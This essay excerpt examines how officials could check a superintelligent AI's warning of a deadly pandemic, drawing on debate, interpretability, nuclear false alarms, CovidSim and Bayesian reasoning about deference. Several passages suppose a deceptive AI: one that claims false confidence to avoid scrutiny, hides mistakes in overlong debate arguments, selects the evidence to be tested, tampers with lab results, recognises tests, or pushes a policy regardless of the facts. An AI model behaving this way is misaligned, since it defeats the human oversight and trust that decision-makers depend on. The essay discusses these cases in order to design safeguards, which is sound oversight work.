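Human raters improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. On the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time. The raters judged better when they saw search results and quotations, but they relied on the AI too much when they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Once they had practised, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse.

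This suggests that the minister's advisers should see the sources for each claim before they see the system's argument, and should concentrate on points where the system is unsure. But the method worked because people did some of the task better than the AI, and because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. A superintelligent system might do every part of epidemiology better than people, and a dishonest one could claim to be sure of the points it wanted nobody to examine.

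Debate has a related weakness. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can make an argument so long that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but cannot find it. The judge then has to weigh a detailed argument against a vague objection. Two copies of the same system may also miss the same mistake, in which case neither will point it out.

Debate would probably be most useful for checking the recommendation. It is hard to show that no cheaper measure would do nearly as well as the closure, but one good counterexample refutes the claim. An opposing system might propose testing every passenger on arrival and isolating those who are infected. The government's experts could evaluate that proposal even though they could not have surveyed every possible policy.

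### Agreement between separately built systems

The minister could also put the question to superintelligent systems from other companies. The unit distance problem is a small example of systems agreeing. After OpenAI's result, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave the same problem to a group of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the agents produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction as OpenAI's.

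The two systems had probably read much of the same mathematics. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to published papers by human mathematicians. Shared reading does little harm in mathematics, because people can check the resulting proof. A forecast can't be checked this way, so a false assumption that both systems had learned could go unnoticed.

Human experts share false assumptions too. Most of those who knew the unit distance problem believed Erdős's conjecture, some for decades, and it was false. Gowers admits it never occurred to him to try to disprove it, because a plausible but mistaken story about a related problem had convinced him it was true.

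A little statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. Suppose *n* systems are equally accurate on average and the correlation between any two systems' errors is *ρ*, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, two systems are worth 1.33 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many systems the minister consulted, they would never be worth more than two.

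She would therefore learn more by making the systems less alike than by consulting more of them. She could give one system only the sewage data and another only the clinic records, and hide each one's answer from the other. If both warned of the same pathogen, a contaminated sewage sample could not explain the agreement. They might still share mistaken ideas about how diseases spread, so their agreement would be stronger evidence that the pathogen exists than that it will kill 100 million people. It would be very weak evidence that the closure would work, since neither system has data from a worldwide halt to passenger travel.

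### Reading the model itself

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model reaches its answers by examining the activity inside it. If their methods worked well enough, officials could look for the actual causes of the 30 per cent estimate instead of relying on the system's explanation.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The trace showed that this account was wrong. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only part of what the model was doing.

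Even when a model writes out its reasoning, experts can be unsure how much thinking it leaves out. Gowers raises the possibility that a lot of unwritten thought lay behind each written step towards the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians could check the proof without seeing that thought, but it would matter for a pandemic forecast, because it might include the reason the system chose 30 per cent rather than 4 per cent.

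For now, researchers could at best use interpretability to answer narrow questions about the warning. They might find signs that the system was treating a question as a test or paying attention to the operator's profits. Failing to find such signs would be weak evidence of honesty, because researchers can look only for patterns they know how to recognise, and a superintelligent system may use concepts nobody has identified.

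Officials can learn something about the causes of the estimate without looking inside the model. They could ask the operator to rerun the same system with each laboratory's samples removed in turn, and demand a cryptographic proof that nothing else had changed. If removing one laboratory's samples cut the estimate from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, they would know to visit that laboratory first.

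## How can the premises be checked when the data cannot be seen?

An inspector who found dirty equipment at that laboratory would undermine the 30 per cent estimate without reading any of the calculation. Even flawless reasoning gives a worthless estimate if a crucial premise is false. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and how it conducts heat to calculate its age as 20 to 40 million years. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, but checking his arithmetic could not have revealed the mistake. Kelvin did not know about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable*.

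Ord and colleagues point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The system has reported only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the minister thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound, and would return to the government's old figure of 0.1 per cent if it were not. Her probability of catastrophe is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 15 per cent. If she learned that a crucial premise was false, she would return to 0.1 per cent. The pathogen might still exist, but this argument would give her no reason to believe in it.

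A long calculation can go wrong in many places. If a pandemic forecast had 1,000 independent premises, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 37 per cent. Most of the premises might hardly affect the result, though, so officials need to find out which ones affect it most.

### Testing each kind of premise

Observations are the easiest premises to test, because somebody can usually repeat them. But repeating an observation can reproduce the original error unless the repeat changes whatever might have caused it. Ord and colleagues note that biologists counted 48 human chromosomes for more than 30 years, although there are 46. Officials should therefore collect fresh sewage, send it to a laboratory that has never handled the earlier samples, and slip in some bottles of clean water. A positive result from the clean water would reveal contamination.

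Officials can test a causal assumption by checking what it predicts. If infected people stay contagious for ten days, as the system assumes, the amount of pathogen in the sewage should rise steeply from week to week, whereas it should fall if they are contagious for only two days. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking a model of disasters against smaller and more common ones. If the system's model predicted ten small outbreaks of new diseases a year and doctors had recorded two, the officials would have reason to doubt its prediction about a large one.

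The assumed effect of the closure is harder to test, because nobody can observe the same year both with and without it. Officials can still check the conditions this effect depends on. A fall in risk from 30 per cent to 3 makes sense only if most countries are still free of the pathogen, so sewage from places far from the suspected source should test negative. The effect also depends on how many people would evade the closure, and past border closures offer some evidence about that. Good results on both would show that the closure could work, but not that it would cut the risk tenfold.

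No prediction can test a value judgement. Even if the system forecast exactly how many people would die in a pandemic and how many would lose their jobs in a closure, the minister would still have to decide how many lost jobs she would accept to prevent one death. A survey could show what the public thinks of this trade-off, but not whether the public is right. The system should therefore state the weights it used, including whether it counts the death of a child as worse than that of an 80-year-old. The minister can then substitute her own weights and check whether the recommendation changes. If it stays the same, she doesn't need to decide whose weights are right.

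### Asking what else must be true

Officials can test observations and causes by the same method, even if the original data stay secret. They suppose that a premise is true, work out what else they should then be able to find, and look for it.

In the travel-closure example, they could ask the system to name places where new samples should contain the pathogen. Suppose a sample from a named place has a 0.9 probability of testing positive if the system's claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. A positive result would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.01, or 90. A negative result would divide them by 0.99/0.1, or about 10. If the minister initially gave the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, a positive result would raise that to about 99 per cent and a negative result would lower it to about 9 per cent.

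The test is powerful because a positive result would be very unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose the system instead predicted that clinics in a northern city would see more coughs in December. That prediction might have a 0.95 probability of coming true if the pathogen existed and 0.9 if it did not, so a correct prediction would multiply the odds that the pathogen exists by less than 1.06. Officials should ask for predictions that would be unlikely to come true if the system were wrong.

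Some of these tests need no new data. If one person caught the pathogen in March and infections doubled every four days, more than 30,000 people would have caught it within two months. If it killed a substantial share of them within weeks, hospitals should have noticed. None has, so the system would need to explain why. The disease might take months to kill, for example, in which case some blood donated in the spring should contain antibodies to the pathogen.

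Antibodies would also be better evidence than another positive sewage sample. Contaminated chemicals could produce false traces of the pathogen's genes in every sample a laboratory handled, but they could not put antibodies in a donor's blood. Even so, antibodies would mainly support the claim that the pathogen exists. The pathogen could still be fairly harmless, and the minister would need different tests before she believed that it might kill 100 million people.

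### When the source chooses the evidence

These numbers hold only if the system does not know the results in advance. Suppose laboratories have already tested sewage from 1,000 plants, and 1 per cent of the samples are positive by mistake. The system could then name ten plants with positive samples even if the pathogen did not exist. If contaminated samples caused these errors, testing the same bottles again would give ten more positives. The claim would almost always pass such a test whether it was true or false, so passing would be almost no evidence for it. An operator who supplied the samples could defeat the test even more simply.

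Officials can make the test informative again by choosing the plants at random and sending their own collectors. If the pathogen shows up in 30 per cent of samples, officials who test 20 plants would find at least three positives about 96 per cent of the time. If the pathogen did not exist, laboratory errors would produce three or more positives in only about one in 1,000 such rounds of testing.

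Random sampling can easily miss a rare pathogen. If only 1 per cent of samples would contain it, testing 20 plants would probably find nothing. The system could instead publish a list of suspect plants before anyone collected new samples. Officials would choose some plants at random from the list and some from outside it, without telling the laboratory which plant each bottle came from. If the claim were true, the positives should come mostly from the listed plants, whereas contamination in the laboratory would produce positives in both groups.

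This check would not catch somebody who had poured the pathogen's genetic material into the drains, or a system that could alter the results on the laboratory's computers. The officials would need blood samples to guard against the first and instruments that the system could not reach to guard against the second.

### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

Military officers have had to judge warnings of catastrophe within minutes, using computers they could not inspect. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars detect the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, describes this "dual phenomenology" as a fundamental feature of the system. The rule is to confirm a warning with a second sensor that detects a different physical effect, because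 the same accident will rarely cause a false reading in both. In October 1979, for instance, a falling piece of a rocket looked on radar like a missile launched from a submarine, but a spent rocket has no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

False alarms were common because designers made the satellites sensitive enough not to miss a launch. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, and no attack came. Choosing how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer launches is a value judgement, although it looks like a technical setting.

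| Date | What the screens showed | What was wrong | What the officers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 Soviet missiles | Simulated attack data had entered the live system | Satellites and other warning systems |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | A faulty chip was inserting the digit 2 | The sensors, and whether the screens agreed |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | A Soviet satellite misread reflected sunlight | The size of the attack, and ground radar |

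In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) says that operators in November 1979 saw unmistakable signs of an all-out attack. The signs were convincing because somebody had designed the data to imitate one. The US Congress's auditors, GAO, report in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had entered the live computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The same attack appeared on screens at other headquarters, but this did not confirm the warning, because all the screens depended on NORAD's computers.

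Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The press blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, since test software had somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander, General Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests could not replicate the exact failure and left open whether a person or a computer was to blame, but the officers had not needed to know the cause to conclude that there were no missiles.

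The warning of June 1980 was much less coherent. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles from submarines, then 200, and later 2,020 land-based missiles. A screen at the Pentagon showed 220 missiles that had already landed, which anyone could have checked by telephone. Hart and Goldwater report that officers recognised the data as false within minutes because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo, *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), that NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed an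 attack.

Bomber crews had nevertheless started their engines, and a command aircraft had taken off in the Pacific. The emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Three days later the fault recurred, and the crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater consider starting the engines a prudent way to protect the aircraft. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) is more critical. It argues that operators gave great weight to a screen that their sensors contradicted, and that their procedures assumed the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. That premise about the enemy had influenced how the operators read the evidence.

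The second sensor may have mattered most during a false alarm in the Carter administration. A military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, the assistant called a third time and said that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates them to June 1980.

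In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw his computer report one American missile and then four more. His orders were to pass the warning to his superiors, according to RFE/RL, but he reported a false alarm instead. He reasoned that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a barrage, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Ground radar showed nothing, but according to Physics Today it would have detected missiles only minutes after the satellites did, so at first the lack of a radar signal was not evidence either way.

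Petrov knew how many missiles the computer had reported and that the system was unproven. He could not know that sunlight had caused the satellite's false alarm, or that the Americans would never try a small surprise attack. He could be certain the alarm was false only when no missiles arrived, about 23 minutes after the warning. If he had passed the report on, his superiors might also have doubted it, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war.

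Petrov's reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when the simulated attack was as large as a real one was expected to be. A superintelligent system that wanted to deceive the minister could likewise make its warning fit everything epidemiologists expect of a pandemic. Her best protection would be evidence the system could not influence, such as blood samples her own officials had collected. As with Petrov's radar, she should count a negative result against the warning only if the pathogen had had time to show up.

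### CovidSim and the inputs that mattered

A second sensor can confirm that a pathogen exists, but forecasts of its death toll usually come from a model. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London used a simulation now called CovidSim to estimate deaths from COVID-19 under different policies. The results helped move the British government from pursuing herd immunity to suppressing the virus. Outsiders could not examine the code at the time, and the team published a reworked version only several weeks later.

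By June the Cambridge scientist Stephen Eglen had rerun the published code and closely reproduced the report's main results. This showed that the numbers came from the model, but it could not show that the model's inputs were right, just as repeating Kelvin's calculation could not have revealed radioactive heat.

In a study published in 2021, Wouter Edeling and colleagues examined the Imperial model's 940 inputs. Many, such as settings for vaccines, had no effect on COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers varied 60 inputs and narrowed these to the 19 that mattered most. They then gave each of the 19 a range of plausible values instead of a single number, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two policies.

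Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) reports that half of the variation in the simulation results came from just three inputs: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before infected people isolated themselves, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The first is a biological fact about the virus, but the other two depend on how people behave, and governments can influence them.

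The relative uncertainty in the outputs was about three times that in the inputs under the stricter policy, and about twice under the looser one. For the stricter policy, the Imperial report gave a total of 8,700 deaths. The average over the new runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many. For the looser policy, a single run with the original inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other plausible inputs produced that many in under 200 days.

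Deaths in Britain rose earlier than the model predicted under either policy, probably because the epidemic had begun sooner than the Imperial team assumed. The team had mainly argued that the country would need several measures at once, and had also shown that doing nothing would be disastrous. It had not claimed it could predict the death count over the following months.

With early access to the code, outsiders could have shown ministers a range of outcomes for each policy instead of one figure. They could also have identified the measurements most worth making, such as how quickly people with symptoms stayed at home. Comparing the first weeks of deaths with the model's curve might have shown that the starting date was wrong. But they still could not have known how well the public would keep to social distancing over the following months, and varying the inputs would not have corrected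 for anything the model left out. The work took thousands of supercomputer runs and help from the model's developers, so the answers would not have come quickly.

Edeling's method treats the model as a black box, so it can be used even if the operator refuses to disclose the model. In the travel-closure example, government epidemiologists could specify plausible ranges for the main inputs. The operator could then run the secret model thousands of times across those ranges and report every result, with a cryptographic proof that nobody had changed the model between runs. The estimated chance of catastrophe might range from 2 to 45 per cent, mostly because it is uncertain how long people stay contagious. Doctors would then know to measure this as soon as they found a patient. The method would not work for inputs that no epidemiologist could interpret, since nobody could say which values were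 plausible.

The minister should ask for the same analysis of the 3 per cent. If that figure depended mainly on how many travellers would obey the closure, no sewage or blood sample could confirm it before the airports closed.

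## How far should the estimate change one's own?

The minister in the travel-closure example began with an estimate of 0.1 per cent, and the system has reported 30 per cent, which is 300 times her figure. If her officials' checks neither refute nor confirm the report, she still has to decide whether to keep her own estimate, adopt the system's or choose something in between.

### Replacing one's own reasons

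The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds a view called preemption, which says that a recognised authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. If a doctor tells a patient who accepts this view that a lump is harmless, the patient still knows that the lump feels hard but no longer counts that as a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

The main argument for preemption is based on track records and goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an adviser answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a minister answers 70. They disagree on 30, and the adviser is right on 25 of those. If the minister always follows the adviser, she scores 90. If she keeps to her own view in six typical disagreements, she can expect to lose five right answers and gain one, which lowers her score to 86. She could do better than 90 only if she could tell which disagreements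 were the adviser's mistakes. Lange thinks the argument is especially attractive for AI systems, which do not get tired and can improve much faster than a human expert.

The argument from track records assumes that the next question is like the ones in the record. Suppose the record contains 1,000 questions, of which only ten concern something unprecedented. The adviser gets 891 of the 990 familiar questions right but only two of the other ten, for an overall score of 89.3 per cent. If the minister would have been right on seven of those ten, deferring would give her five fewer correct answers, and she couldn't tell this from the overall score. But she might have been right on only one, since her epidemiologists have no record with undetected pathogens either. For a warning like this one, the argument therefore doesn't show whether she should defer or keep her estimate of 0.1 per cent.

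Absurd advice is also a problem for preemption. Critics imagine a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the patient's own reasons no longer count, she seems to have no grounds for refusing. Defenders answer that she can stop treating the doctor as an authority. She may be 99 per cent sure that he is a good guide to her health, but she is much more certain that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour.

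This answer is sensible, but it implies that the content of the advice is evidence about the adviser. A warning the minister would have thought very unlikely should make her more worried about a pathogen and somewhat less sure of the system.

### Adding the report to everything else

Lange rejects preemption for AI. People who know that a system usually outperforms them may assume that it has already considered everything they know. If a whole community relies on the system, its members may have no way to notice that it has gone wrong. And somebody who gives up her own reasons in exchange for a bare number is left with no reasons at all. On his "total evidence" view, a user adds the system's output to her other evidence and gives it a lot of weight. She should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

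1. The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, for example if the system's forecasts of ordinary outbreaks run too high.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees. The government's epidemiologists probably don't qualify, but a second superintelligent system would.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system may not have considered.

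Otherwise she defers. These conditions are a useful checklist, but they determine only whether she should defer, not how far she should change her estimate. In the travel-closure example, the claim probably lies outside the validated domain, so the minister should hesitate, but she can't work out from the conditions whether her own estimate should then be 20 per cent or 0.2 per cent.

The fourth condition also needs care, because it is easy to count the same evidence twice. The minister's best reason for doubt is that no hospital has noticed unusual deaths. Suppose this lack of reports is one third as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong. If the system's estimate didn't account for it, she should divide the odds by three, which lowers the probability from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. If the estimate did account for it, the 30 per cent already includes that reduction and she shouldn't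 make it again. A system that reads clinic records has almost certainly taken the hospitals into account. It is less likely to have data on an unrecorded freezer failure at one of the laboratories in March.

Another view, epistemic heed, is meant specifically for superintelligent systems. It holds that people should reason for themselves as far as they can, compare their conclusion with the system's, and take the system's very seriously where the two differ. The motive is partly ethical, since people lose good judgement if they stop using it, and this would be a loss even if the system never made a mistake. Lange adds a practical worry that experts who always defer will become unable to catch its errors.

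Heeding the report would help the minister if she wrote down her own estimate and her reasons before reading it, because she would then have a starting point that the report could not have influenced. But heeding an opinion is also supposed to include understanding the reasoning and data behind it, and she can't do that with an opaque calculation. Heeding also gives her no way to decide where to end up between 0.1 and 30 per cent.

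### Trusting a forecaster without copying her

The usual rule for deferring to a probability is to adopt it exactly. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this rule fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose the minister learns for certain that a particular adviser is the real expert, but the adviser is only 80 per cent sure of it. To adopt all his opinions, she would have to become only 80 per cent sure of something she knows.

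"Deference Done Better" proposes that to defer to someone is to prefer using their probabilities instead of one's own for any decision. It compares this to giving someone power of attorney, except that the expert supplies only the probabilities and the person who defers keeps their own values. It proves that deference in this sense is equivalent to "total trust", which means that on learning that the expert's estimate of something is at least a certain amount, one's own estimate should be at least that amount.

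Most experts deserve trust only on some subjects, and Dorst and colleagues show that trust of this limited kind does not require copying, even when the expert has no doubts about herself. For example, suppose a weather forecaster has the following record over 120 days:

| Her forecast of rain | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 75% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
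| 25% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0% |

When she says 75 per cent, a listener who knows this record should conclude 70. But it rained on 45 of the 60 days when she said 75 per cent or more, which is 75 per cent, so the listener can still trust her about rain.

Suppose that every morning somebody offers the listener a 72-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Without a forecast, he would put the chance of rain at 50 per cent.

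- If he ignores the forecasts, he never buys a ticket and gains nothing.
- If he lets the forecaster's figures decide, he buys 60 tickets for $43.20, collects $45 and gains $1.80.
- If he corrects her 75 per cent to 70, he buys only on the ten days when she is certain. He pays $7.20, collects $10 and gains $2.80.

Deciding by her figures is therefore better than ignoring them, and correcting them first is better still. The minister may be in the same position. She could reasonably think that the system's figures would lead to better decisions than her own, and still put the risk below 30 per cent.

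But total trust is a demanding condition. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts somebody's estimate of a quantity only if she expects it to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure, so expecting a better Brier score is not enough. For the minister, the test is whether, when the system reported a chance of 30 per cent or more, catastrophe would follow at least 30 per cent of the time if nobody acted. The listener could answer the equivalent question from 120 days of weather, but the minister has to estimate the answer in some other way.

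### What if the argument is unsound?

One way to decide how far to move is to ask how likely the system's argument is to be sound. By the formula of Ord and colleagues used earlier for the premises, the minister's credence should be 0.3 × P(A) + 0.001 × (1 − P(A)), where P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound. Any doubt about the argument leaves some weight on her old figure of 0.1 per cent, so she should believe the full 30 per cent, as preemption requires, only if she is certain that the argument is sound.

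Ord and colleagues wrote about very low estimates, where the same doubt pushes the answer up. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one in 1,000 that the disaster happens in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million. They were thinking of particle accelerators. One analysis had put the chance that an American accelerator would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than two in a billion a year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3 per cent. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

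With a high estimate, doubt about the argument pulls the answer down. It also shrinks what the closure can be expected to achieve, if the system's 3 per cent comes from the same argument:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Risk without the closure | Risk with the closure | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 3% | 27 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.6% | 13.5 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.35 |

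The reduction could easily be smaller. If the argument about the pathogen has a 50% chance of being sound, and the closure has a 50% chance of working as described and would otherwise do nothing, the expected reduction is a quarter of 27 points, or 6.75.

Ord and colleagues' correction is large here because nobody has been able to examine the argument. They say the correction hardly matters for moderately high probabilities, which include 30 per cent, but they were thinking of arguments that experts had examined and found convincing. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 1,000, the minister's figure would fall only from 30 per cent to 29.97 per cent.

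### Theory, model and calculation

A single figure for soundness is hard to judge, so Ord and colleagues divide it into three. The theory is the general background, such as Newton's account of gravity. The model applies the theory to the case, for example by choosing which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path, and it includes the observations. The calculation works out what the model implies. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then

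P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question, so Newton's theory is adequate for an asteroid but not for an electron.

History has examples of each failure. Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because his theory left out radioactivity. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, understood the relevant physics, but their model neglected reactions in one form of lithium. They expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

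People often miscalculate. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results were flawed. A superintelligent system would make far fewer errors, so most of the minister's doubt should concern the theory and the model. Suppose she gives the theory a 0.8 probability of being sound, the model 0.6 and the calculation 0.95. The whole argument then has a 46 per cent chance of being sound, and her credence in the catastrophe is 13.7 per cent. A formal proof that the calculation was correct would raise her credence only to 14.5 per cent. Blood tests that raised her confidence in the model from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise it to 20.6 per cent.

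A separate argument for the same conclusion would also help. A later safety study of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider gave three. First, any black holes the collider made would evaporate. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays were harmless, and known physics suggests they could not. Third, if they lasted and did lose their charge, dense stars would have captured similar ones made by cosmic rays, and the survival of those stars rules out any that could consume the Earth quickly. Similarly, if the system had two independent arguments for 30 per cent, each with an even chance of being sound, both would fail only a quarter of the time, and the minister's credence would be 22.5 per cent instead of 15.

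She also has to decide what to believe if the argument fails. By returning to 0.1 per cent, she assumes that she has learned nothing, but the sewage signals might still be strange enough to worry her. If she put the risk at 1 per cent even without a sound argument, a 5 per cent chance that the argument is sound would raise her estimate to almost 2.5 per cent instead of 1.6.

### The report as an alarm

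The minister can also ignore the argument and treat the report like a smoke alarm. She then needs three numbers: how likely it was, before the report, that a pathogen would kill 100 million people within the year if nobody acted; how often the system would warn of such a pathogen; and how often it would warn when there was none.

The government's old estimate implies that 1,000 out of a million years like this one would contain a real threat. If the system detects 90 per cent of real threats, it gives 900 correct warnings. If its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, it also gives 9,990 false warnings in the other 999,000 years. Only 900 of the 10,890 warnings, or 8.3 per cent, are correct.

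This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *p* is the earlier probability, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability of a real threat after a warning is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| False-alarm rate | False warnings in a million years | Probability of a real threat after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 899,100 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% |

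At a false-alarm rate of 90 per cent, the system warns just as often without a threat as with one, so the minister learns nothing from its warning. A system whose goal was to get the airports closed regardless of the facts might behave like this. For the warning to raise her own estimate to 30 per cent, she would have to put the false-alarm rate at about 0.2 per cent. Showing that the rate was that low would take about 1,400 independent reviews without a false alarm, by the calculation used earlier for forecasting records.

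The false-alarm rate and the earlier probability must refer to the same period. If the system reviewed the data every week, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, it would give at least one false warning in 41 per cent of quiet years. Learning that it had warned at least once that year would then raise the minister's credence to only 0.2 per cent.

Historians and epidemiologists can estimate the earlier probability from past pandemics. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent would raise the answer from 8.3 to 21 per cent. Officials could estimate the detection rate by secretly feeding the system data from invented outbreaks, but this rate matters less, because even perfect detection would raise the answer only from 8.3 to 9.1 per cent. They could estimate the false-alarm rate from the system's record in quiet years,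 and by running copies of it on deliberately contaminated data to see how often they raise false alarms. These tests could give misleading rates if the system recognised them.

### Why the two methods disagree

The soundness formula gives 15 per cent if the argument has an even chance of being sound, while Bayes' rule gives 0.9 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The soundness formula applies to this particular argument and treats 30 per cent as the right answer if the argument holds. Bayes' rule, used in this way, applies to all warnings from the system and does not use the figure in the report. An official who has spent a week studying the argument's premises may be better at judging soundness, while one who has watched the system for ten years may know more about its false alarms.

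The minister should not apply one method to the result of the other. Contaminated samples both make an argument unsound and cause false alarms, so she would discount for them twice.

She can use each method to check the other, because both are estimates of the same probability. If she keeps the other inputs fixed, the matching values are:

| False-alarm rate | Chance of soundness that gives the same answer |
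|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 27% |
| 10% | 3% |

A decision-maker can easily contradict herself by giving the system's argument an even chance of being sound while also believing that the system raises a false alarm in one quiet year out of ten. A false alarm from a superintelligent system would probably come with a convincing argument too, so the argument is not much more likely to be sound just because it convinces her advisers.

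New evidence has the same effect under either method. Suppose she is at 0.9 per cent, and officials then find antibodies in stored blood that would be ten times as likely if the threat were real as if the warning were a false alarm. Her credence rises to 8.3 per cent, the same as if the false-alarm rate had been 1 per cent from the start. This holds only if whatever might have caused a false warning could not also have produced the antibodies.

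### Has the system already allowed for its own errors?

A defender of the system may object to this discounting because a superintelligent system will already have allowed for contaminated samples and faulty models. Perhaps its argument alone supported an estimate of 50 per cent, and it reported 30 per cent to allow for a 40 per cent chance that the samples were bad. If the minister then multiplies that 30 per cent by her own 60 per cent chance that the samples are good, she gets 18 per cent and has counted the contamination twice.

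The objection is right about that, and she should ask the system which errors its figure already covers so she can leave them out of her own estimate of soundness. But Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would take a further argument, which could also be flawed. The system's 40 per cent for bad samples could also be wrong, for example because nobody told it that the laboratories shared a supplier.

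More importantly, the system's doubts are about the pathogen and its own reasoning, whereas the minister also has doubts about the system. It may know that it is honest, but she doesn't, and a lying system could easily claim to have allowed for every error. If she knew that it was honest and well calibrated on catastrophes, the objection would succeed and she should believe 30 per cent, but she is still trying to find that out.

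### Are the inputs only guesses?

Another objection is that nobody knows the chance that the argument is sound, or the false-alarm rate, so the answers are guesses that look like measurements. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are rarely available, but argue that even crude ones can change how one sees a risk. They add that even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their own paper is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the chance of disaster in their example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

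The minister is guessing even if she refuses to calculate. If she accepts 30 per cent, she assumes that the argument is certainly sound, and if she stays at 0.1 per cent, she assumes that the warning carries no information. If asked to guess, she would probably choose something less extreme than either.

A more serious problem is that people can choose guesses to suit the answer they want. An official who favoured the closure could assume a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and get an answer of 47 per cent. A colleague who opposed it could assume a rate of 10 per cent and get 0.9 per cent, and neither guess would look absurd. Ord and colleagues warn that people who hope for a particular result tend to reach it, and suggest having one team assess the risk while another argues that the danger is real. Here the government would also need a team to argue that the warning is false.

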